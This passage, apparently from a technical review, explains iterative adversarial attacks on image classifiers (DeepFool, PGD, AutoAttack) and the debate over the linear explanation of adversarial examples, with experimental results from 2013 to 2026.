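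rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,  xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ

DeepFool stops when the label changes, and the perturbation is the sum of the steps. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. For a single pixel with f(x) = x² − 1, the boundary is at x = 1. At a starting value of 2, f is 3 and the gradient is 4, so the first linearization gives a step of −0.75. This leads to 1.25, three quarters of the way to the boundary. The second step leads to 1.025 and the third to 1.0003. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, as often happens with networks too, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. Here that moves the pixel to 0.98, on the other side.

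With more than two classes there are several boundaries to choose from. Let c be the original label and f_k the logit of class k. For every other class k, the attacker computes the logit gap f_k(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) and the difference of the gradients, v_k = ∇f_k(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ). If the logits were linear, the distance to the boundary with class k would be

d_k = |f_k(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)| / ‖v_k‖

DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and steps straight to that linearized boundary:

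rᵢ = |f_l(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)|·v_l / ‖v_l‖²

The algorithm then recomputes all the distances, and the nearest class may change. The nearest class need not have the second-highest logit. A class that trails by 1, with a gradient difference of length 2, is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 3, with a gradient difference of length 10, is 0.3 away. Because the algorithm always picks the nearest class, an attacker cannot use it to produce a chosen label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out.

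For a max-norm budget, the step becomes |f_l − f_c|·sign(v_l) / ‖v_l‖₁, where ‖v_l‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v_l's entries. This resembles an FGSM step, except that the algorithm computes the size of the change instead of taking it as given. In the two-pixel example, each pixel would move by 1.2 / 7 ≈ 0.171. The earlier solution changes its second pixel by more, 0.192, but has a slightly smaller 2-norm.

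On a deep network, DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It needed fewer than three iterations on average to change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with FGSM and with the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues. The figures below are average perturbation sizes as fractions of the image's norm.

| Network (data) | DeepFool, 2-norm | 2013 search, 2-norm | FGSM, 2-norm | DeepFool, max norm | FGSM, max norm |
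|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | not given | 0.035 | not given | not given |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | not given | 0.047 | not given | not given |

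The 2-norm columns exaggerate the advantage of iteration, because FGSM is designed for the max norm. Its perturbations are four or five times as large as DeepFool's in the 2-norm, but only two to three times as large in the max norm. The max-norm comparison still somewhat favors DeepFool, which fits the size of the perturbation to each image. The researchers gave FGSM the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so images that needed only a small change received the same ε as the difficult ones. They also found that on some datasets FGSM never fooled the network on every image, however large they made ε, so a better size for the single step would not have closed the whole gap.

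DeepFool's advantage over the 2013 search is mainly speed, since its perturbations are only slightly smaller. For the Network in Network model, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, the 2013 search took more than 50, and FGSM took 0.18.

An attack that overstates the necessary perturbation can also mislead researchers who use it to measure or improve robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on adversarial examples. DeepFool examples raised the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for Network in Network, and slightly lowered the error on unaltered images. FGSM examples could reduce robustness, and they raised LeNet's error on unaltered MNIST images from 1% to 4.4%. The researchers suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large, since some of them actually change the digit. When they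 doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations, the trained network became less robust. This does not contradict the improvement on MNIST reported by Goodfellow and colleagues, who mixed clean and adversarial losses throughout training.

### The basic iterative method and its targeted version

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead kept FGSM's fixed max-norm budget and divided the step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

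xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α·sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

where J is the loss, y the true label and α the size of one step. Clip returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of that range, and also keeps it between 0 and 255. Kurakin and his coauthors used α = 1, a single brightness step, and the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. For ε = 16 that makes 20 iterations, a few more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its range.

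If the signs of the gradient never changed, every pixel would move in one direction until it reached its limit, and the result would be the FGSM perturbation. Iteration can therefore help only when some signs change between the original image and that limit. Its improvement over FGSM is a rough measure of how nonlinear the loss is at that scale, although the softmax loss is somewhat curved even when the logits are linear. Iterative attacks can also change some pixels by less than the limit, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount.

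An untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. To get more interesting ones, Kurakin and his coauthors chose as a target the class t to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, typically something as unlike a dog as an aeroplane. The target's loss, J(x, t), falls as the target's probability rises, so the attacker has to lower it and reverses the sign of the step:

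xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α·sign(∇J(xₙ, t)))

This is the iterative least-likely-class method. The sign and the label have to change together. Changing only the label would push the image away from the target, and changing only the sign would make the model more confident in the correct label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* compares the untargeted step to undoing training and the targeted step to training on a wrong label.

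The gradient also explains why the targeted step works well on a confident network. For linear logits with weight vectors wⱼ, the targeted step follows the sign of w_t − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ. If the network puts nearly all its probability on the true class y, this difference is close to w_t − w_y, the direction that raises the target's logit relative to the true class's. The untargeted gradient, Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − w_y, is then close to zero. Taking the sign restores its size, but the step's direction then depends on small differences among improbable classes.

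An attacker can aim the targeted version at any other class, and can also run it for a single step. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by the same three researchers, compared these variants on ImageNet using Inception v3, a 2015 network that classified about 78% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives the network's accuracy on perturbed images, with ε measured on the 0–255 brightness scale.

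| Attack on Inception v3 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Even at ε = 2, a single step fools the network on most of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and a larger single step barely helps. Repeated untargeted steps do little better, and only repeated steps toward a target class reduce accuracy to almost zero. The untargeted attack seems to make no progress on about a quarter of the images. At ε = 16, the true class still ranks first for 25.9% of images and in the top five for only 28.8%, so when the attack pushes the true class out of first place, it usually pushes it out of the top five as well. Iteration alone therefore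 does not guarantee a strong attack, because the choice of loss also matters.

Training on one-step examples did not protect against iterative attacks. It raised Inception v3's accuracy on one-step least-likely-class examples at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy on iterative examples was still only 1.5%. Kurakin and his coauthors also tried training on iterative examples, but this didn't help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

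### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had more success with smaller images. They treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is any perturbation within the budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the worst perturbation for a given network, and the defender solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep the loss from that perturbation small. A solution with a small enough loss would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget could do much damage.

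They attacked the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first picks a random point x₀ within the budget around the original image, then repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α·sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

where Π is projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, the budget is 8, and the random start puts it at 105. Steps of 2 take it to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. For a 2-norm budget of 1, projection would instead shrink the whole perturbation, for example from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). In the max norm, projection is the same operation as the clipping in the basic iterative method, so the two attacks differ only in the starting point. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) accordingly treats them as equivalent.

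To train a network, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of images and then updated the weights on the perturbed images alone. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this for smooth functions when there is only one worst perturbation, because the gradient of the loss at that perturbation is then also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD finds only local maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the worst-case loss did fall steadily in training.

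To explore how hard the inner problem is, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different perturbations, almost at right angles to one another, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, though they conceded that a rare, isolated one could exist. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and under a linear approximation made there, they would be harmless.

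The measurements of the gain from iteration used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with ε = 8 brightness levels and PGD steps of 2 levels. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer as the simple one.

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | FGSM from a random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
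| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, on FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, on PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

For the simple network with ordinary training, one gradient step fools it on about two thirds of the test images, and twenty steps also fool it on nearly all the rest. This is a mixed result for the linear explanation. The gradient at the original image usually gives a harmful direction, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but for a quarter of the images, a single linear approximation misses adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The difference shrinks at smaller budgets, where Mądry and his coauthors report that the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Extra steps also gain much less on the network trained with PGD, as expected if its loss is closer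 to linear within the budget.

Attacks that used more computation found more errors, even on networks trained to be robust. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network correctly classified 95.6% of FGSM examples, 93.2% of examples from 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% of examples from the strongest of 20 PGD runs of 100 steps each. Accuracy against a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robustness.

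### Transfer and survival on paper

Kurakin and his coauthors found that adversarial examples made with iterative methods transfer less well between networks than those made with FGSM. They made examples at ε = 16 for four ImageNet networks (three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4), kept those that fooled the source network, and tried them on each of the others. Between 47% and 59% of the FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class method. Any misclassification counted, even if it wasn't the class the attack aimed for. They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the source network.

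Part of this difference comes from the selection. Counting all images, instead of only the attacks that succeeded on the source network, gave an average error of about 51% for FGSM, about 46% for the basic iterative method, and still only about 30% for the least-likely-class method. These figures include the errors that the networks make without any attack.

By contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that iterative attacks transferred better than FGSM on CIFAR-10. Between networks with ordinary training, transferred FGSM examples left the second network with an accuracy of 21% to 35%, while transferred seven-step PGD examples left it with 0% to 11%. PGD examples from an independently trained copy of the simple network reduced its accuracy to 6.6%, well below the 27.5% that FGSM achieved with the network's own gradients. Oddly, transferred PGD examples reduced the wide network's accuracy to 0.0%,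 although PGD examples made for that network left it at 4.1%. Still, the overall difference is too large to dismiss, and the similarity of the networks does not explain it, since both groups tested pairs that differed only in their random seeds. The two studies differ in their data, their step sizes and how well the iterative attack worked on the network it was made for. Weaker transfer is therefore a property of particular iterative attacks, above all the targeted one on ImageNet, and not of iteration in general.

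Printing and photographing an adversarial image also tests how delicate its perturbation is. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and classified the cropped photographs. Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen images at ε = 16. The last column gives the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

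| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The order of the attacks reverses completely, and the crudest attack survives best. Selecting only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence made the iterative attacks even more fragile, and 60% and 87.5% of their images no longer fooled it. These results are for perturbations optimised only for the digital image, with no allowance for the camera.

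### Iterative attacks in current evaluations

PGD became the usual way to measure robustness, but its fixed settings were a weakness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified the fixed step size as one of two main causes of failure. The paper's Auto-PGD attack starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

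The second cause is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops moving. The basic iterative method may have stalled on Inception v3 for a similar reason, though that network was trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. A defender can make the gradient vanish by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels. Croce and Hein made PGD effective against one published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by a constant, which showed that much of its apparent robustness came from this effect. Their alternative loss is minus the gap between the logits of the true class and its nearest rival, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this loss. If the true class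 has the largest logit, logits of 10, 8 and 5 give −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and so do logits of 1,000, 800 and 500.

Across 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step PGD attack with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the new one, so the loss mattered considerably more than the schedule of steps. Croce and Hein then combined Auto-PGD on both losses with FAB, which searches for a nearby boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They tested this ensemble, called AutoAttack, on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. The difference exceeded 10% for 13 of the classifiers.

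AutoAttack remains the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it a widely accepted protocol. Researchers sometimes trim it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and estimates that these changes make the measured accuracies about 0.5% too high. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls plain PGD arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack. The testing suite in *Auto-ART* (2026) runs FGSM, 100-step PGD and Auto-PGD under max-norm budgets, and DeepFool under 2-norm budgets.

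The main dispute now is whether defences should be evaluated at a fixed perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for attacks that find the smallest perturbation for each image, as DeepFool did, because these show how accuracy falls at every budget. A ranking at one value of ε can be unstable, and varying the 2-norm budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. Their own ensembles of smallest-perturbation attacks matched or beat AutoAttack under the 2-norm on 12 of 13 held-out defences. The attacks in such an ensemble should also be chosen carefully. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares 102 gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the smallest known perturbation, reports five programming errors and inconsistent results from different implementations of the same attack.

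## Objections to the linear explanation and measurements of trained networks, 2016–2026

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin challenged this with experiments on linear classifiers, where the claim should hold most exactly. They used support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained to separate two classes by the widest margin, and measured perturbations in the 2-norm. Other researchers then measured the linearity of trained deep networks and tested whether less linear networks resist attacks better.

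### Does a larger image make a classifier more vulnerable?

According to the dot-product argument, the effect of an aligned perturbation grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score w·x grows in the same proportion if the pixels and weights keep their distributions, so the effect does not grow relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise at both sizes, and trained a linear SVM on each set. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of unaltered digits. The larger images were no easier to attack, despite having 51 times as many pixels. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

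The formula for the distance to a linear boundary explains this result. In the max norm, that distance is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Extra pixels increase the denominator, but their effect on the numerator depends on how their contributions to the score combine. For example, a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 entries. Suppose each entry is 0.25 away from its average value and all the weights have the same size. If every entry pushes the score the same way, the boundary is 0.25 away, or 64 brightness steps. If the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, the boundary is only about 0.0006 away, a sixth of one step. Enlarging a digit roughly duplicates its pixels, so the numerator and denominator grow together and the distance stays the same. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that the number of pixels alone makes a classifier vulnerable, but it doesn't show what happens to a deep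 network's weights when the images get larger.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, kept the idea that the fault lies in the classifier rather than the data, but corrected how fast a perturbation's effect grows with the number of inputs. Engineers usually start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d for a layer with d inputs, because larger weights would make the signals grow from layer to layer. If a perturbation changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, it adds up d contributions of typical size ε/√d, so its effect grows as √d instead of d. Going from 784 to 40,000 pixels therefore multiplies the effect by about 7 rather than 51.

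Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for networks with random weights and then tested it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters on each size. After training, the average ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input still grew in proportion to √d, and PGD attacks succeeded more often on the larger images, although accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size. They found much the same dependence when they shrank real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, so copying pixels does not explain it.

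Both groups enlarged images without adding information, which made the deep networks more vulnerable but not the linear SVM. A plausible reason is that the two kinds of training treat irrelevant weights differently. Suppose enlargement turns one pixel into a block of four equal pixels. The score then depends only on the sum of the block's weights, so the weights (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) have no effect on any enlarged image. But an attacker can change the four pixels separately, and can raise the score by 0.04ε by moving each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. SVM training penalises large weights, which removes these useless differences between weights. In a fully connected first layer, plain gradient descent leaves the differences at their random starting values, because equal pixels produce equal weight updates. The networks in the experiment were convolutional, so this explanation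 applies to them only loosely. It does fit the further finding that training on PGD examples weakened the dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class separates the classes perfectly, ignoring the left half and weighting the right half evenly. To change the label, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, by which point a person would also see the other class. Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is artificial, but it refutes the literal claim that linearity in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not refute the weaker claim that linear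 models can have adversarial examples in high dimensions, but that claim does not predict which problems will have them.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation depends on directions in which the data hardly vary. Real images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines where the decision boundary cuts through that region but may have little influence on its angle. If the boundary tilts until it runs almost alongside the data, every image is close to it, even though it still separates the classes.

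Tilting can bring a flat boundary close to the data without any nonlinearity, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose one class clusters tightly around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0), and the second coordinate never differs from zero by more than 0.01. With the weight vector (1, 0), the boundary is at a distance of 1 from the centre of each cluster. The weight vector (0.1, 0.995) has almost the same length and labels the data just as well, because the second coordinate changes scores of about ±0.1 by at most 0.01. But its boundary is only 0.1 from each centre. Moving the point (1, 0) to (1, −0.11) therefore changes the label, although no real example has such a second coordinate.

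Tanay and Griffin measure the boundary's tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the difference between the average images of the two classes. The boundary can tilt a lot without reducing accuracy much. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of the points.

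They then produced strong adversarial examples in the black-and-white problem by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM forced to fit every training image, including the noise, had a tilt of 87°, and almost imperceptible, noise-like perturbations changed its labels. A properly regularised SVM had a tilt of only 3°, and its adversarial examples were very weak. On the ordinary MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. This agrees with Karpathy's finding that regularisation made linear ImageNet classifiers harder to fool.

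From this, Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting. Their own results make overfitting a doubtful cause, because a strong tilt can accompany better accuracy on new images. When they rescaled every pixel before training, the SVM had a tilt of about 86° but misclassified only 1.2% of test digits, slightly fewer than without rescaling. An attacker could change its labels by altering pixels outside the digit.

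Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, looked for signs of tilted decision boundaries in deep networks. They trained a generative model on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, then measured how much adversarial images changed when the model reconstructed them. A small change suggests that an image lies close to the region of real images. Adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks changed less than those for ordinary networks, and training with stronger attacks reduced the change further. This is consistent with their conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt. They observed the boundary directly only in a small network with two inputs, where ordinary training produced a tilted boundary and adversarial training straightened it.

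### Visible and invisible perturbations

Tanay and Griffin also doubt that we can learn much about deep networks from the linear models of 2014. Fooling the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s took a clearly visible change, whereas GoogLeNet mislabelled the panda after an invisible one. The perturbation for the linear model also looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one for GoogLeNet looks like noise. They conclude that linear models have a weaker kind of adversarial example, which cannot explain the imperceptible kind.

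This comparison changes the dataset as well as the model. Deep networks also need visible perturbations on MNIST. In the 2013 experiments, a network with two hidden layers needed almost as large a change as a linear classifier did. Relative to the image, DeepFool's perturbations were about 100 times as large for a deep network on MNIST as for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. Most of the difference in size therefore seems to come from the images. The tilted SVMs further weaken the objection, because they are linear classifiers with faint, noise-like adversarial perturbations.

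The experiments show that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples but does not always have them. It is vulnerable when it puts enough weight on directions that the training data barely constrain, and high-dimensional images have many such directions. The 2014 argument explains how an attacker exploits those weights, but not why training produces them.

### Counting the linear pieces

For deep networks, researchers also had to check the premise that the network is close to linear near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a straight line between two inputs. It works one layer at a time. Within a piece that is linear up to that layer, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the point where it crosses zero is easy to calculate. For example, if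 the input goes from −1 at one end of the piece to 3 at the other, the ReLU switches on a quarter of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at every such point and repeats the procedure in the next layer until it has the exact pieces for the whole network. Because it considers only a line, it avoids the enormous number of pieces in the full input space and often finishes in seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units.

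Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each image to an FGSM example that changed its label, and another to a random perturbation of the same size. They reasoned that if the linear explanation held, the image and its adversarial example would lie in the same linear piece of the network. The FGSM lines instead crossed many pieces, usually more than the random lines did. In one comparison, ordinary networks had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length in the FGSM direction as in the random direction, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The median ratio was 1.22 for PGD-trained networks and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, which uses calculated bounds on the effect of any perturbation within the budget. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

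That conclusion is too strong, because Goodfellow and colleagues needed only enough linearity for one gradient step to work. A function with a thousand pieces is almost straight if their slopes all lie between 1.00 and 1.01, while a function with two pieces of slope 1 and −1 is not. A higher number of pieces in the FGSM direction may even follow from the dot-product argument, because an aligned perturbation shifts the inputs of hidden units further than a random one does, so more of those inputs are likely to cross zero.

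Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that counting the pieces was not enough, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in all the pieces along the line to the adversarial example. The average error, weighted by the length of each piece, was above 250%. This is much better evidence against linearity, since it shows that the gradient changes substantially within the length of an attack. But a large error in the gradient need not mean a large error in the predicted loss, because only the gradient's component along the line affects how the loss changes there. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and becomes (1, 2.5) further on. The error is 250% of the original gradient's length, but the predicted loss is still exact for a step along the first coordinate. A more direct test would compare the predicted rise in the loss, g·η, with the actual rise.

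Experiments with iterative attacks come closer to such a test. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight brightness steps, PGD caused errors on about a quarter of the images that FGSM did not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found stronger evidence for a first-order explanation at a smaller budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with various penalties and forms of adversarial training, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than one brightness step. Whatever the training method, a network's average gradient norm almost determined its vulnerability. The linear approximation therefore seems good for the smallest attacks but only partly adequate at eight brightness steps.

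How much the decision boundary curves also depends on the direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of adversarial robustness by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows two-dimensional slices through the decision regions around a single image. The boundary is nearly flat in some slices and strongly curved in others, and it is far from the image in a slice along two random directions.

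### Steepness and hidden gradients

If near-linear behaviour causes adversarial examples, one might expect less linear models to resist them better. The RBF networks of 2014 seemed to support this, at least in having low confidence when they were wrong. But a model's resistance depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. For a perturbation δ, write the change in the loss as

J(x + δ) − J(x) = g·δ + r(δ)

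where r(δ) is whatever the linear approximation misses. Within a max-norm budget ε, the change can be no larger than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, where γ is the largest size of r(δ) within the budget. The first term measures steepness and the second measures departure from linearity. A network with γ = 0 is perfectly linear within the budget, yet it is robust if its gradient is small and vulnerable if its gradient is large. At ε = 8/255, a gradient with ‖g‖₁ = 10 allows the loss to rise by 0.3, and one with ‖g‖₁ = 200 allows it to rise by 6.3. A network with a zero gradient and a large γ is different again. It may be highly vulnerable, but FGSM would not reveal this.

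Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 as a defence designed to break linearity. It replaces each brightness value with a row of binary digits, one for each threshold. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a brightness of 0.35 exceeds the first three and becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The first layer has a separate weight for each threshold, so its response to brightness can change by a different amount at each one instead of following a straight line. Changing the brightness between thresholds has no effect, so the gradient with respect to the original pixel is zero there.

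A staircase function can still rise as much overall as a straight line. Suppose the steps are 1/16 wide and an attacker raises every pixel by 1/32. If brightness values are spread evenly, about half of the pixels cross a threshold, and each of those has the effect of a full step. Over many pixels, the total effect is about the same as for a straight line. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this to defeat the encoding. They ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient using the slope of a smooth approximation. Defences that rely on gradient masking make the input gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, attacks with reconstructed gradients of this kind overcame the leading defences of that type.

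### When single-step training fails

Adversarial training with FGSM can unintentionally mask gradients. The training lowers the loss at a single point, x + ε·sign(g), where g is the loss gradient. The network can achieve this by flattening the loss throughout the perturbation budget, or by bending it so that the gradient points towards a harmless perturbation. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples did the latter, so it resisted FGSM but not PGD.

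Tramèr and colleagues described this as a degenerate solution in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). They exposed it with perturbations made for other networks, and by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. But the random step is not a reliable test, because it did not expose it in the wide network of Mądry and colleagues.

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter made single-step training much more useful by starting each training perturbation at a random point within the budget. They also identified catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in the same year that this does not require a deep network, since a single convolutional filter can make a network highly nonlinear near an image. They found that random starts help mainly because they shorten the perturbation on average. Their remedy penalises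 local nonlinearity directly, by adding a term proportional to

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))

where η is a random point within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The term is zero when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Random starts and linearity penalties have not fully solved the problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares a new method with results from a common benchmark. A selection of the results appears below, showing accuracy against AutoAttack at a budget of eight brightness steps, with the standard deviation across random seeds. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

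| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| Gradient alignment (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE, a penalty on local nonlinearity | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| LIET, the best earlier single-step method by average on Tiny-ImageNet | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
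| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| PGD (multi-step) | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

These scores understate how often training collapses, because the benchmark evaluates each run at the epoch with the best validation accuracy against PGD, which can come before a collapse. Still, the large spreads for random starts and ELLE on CIFAR-10 show that their success depends heavily on the seed. The last two rows show that averaging the weights during training raises the score of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by about six points, so plain PGD is a weak baseline for judging the single-step methods.

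Pan also gives the most detailed account of a collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Checkpoints 100 batches apart showed that accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. More closely spaced checkpoints showed that this cosine began to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. A three-step PGD attack did not reveal the failure, because the network's accuracy against it rose to 86%.

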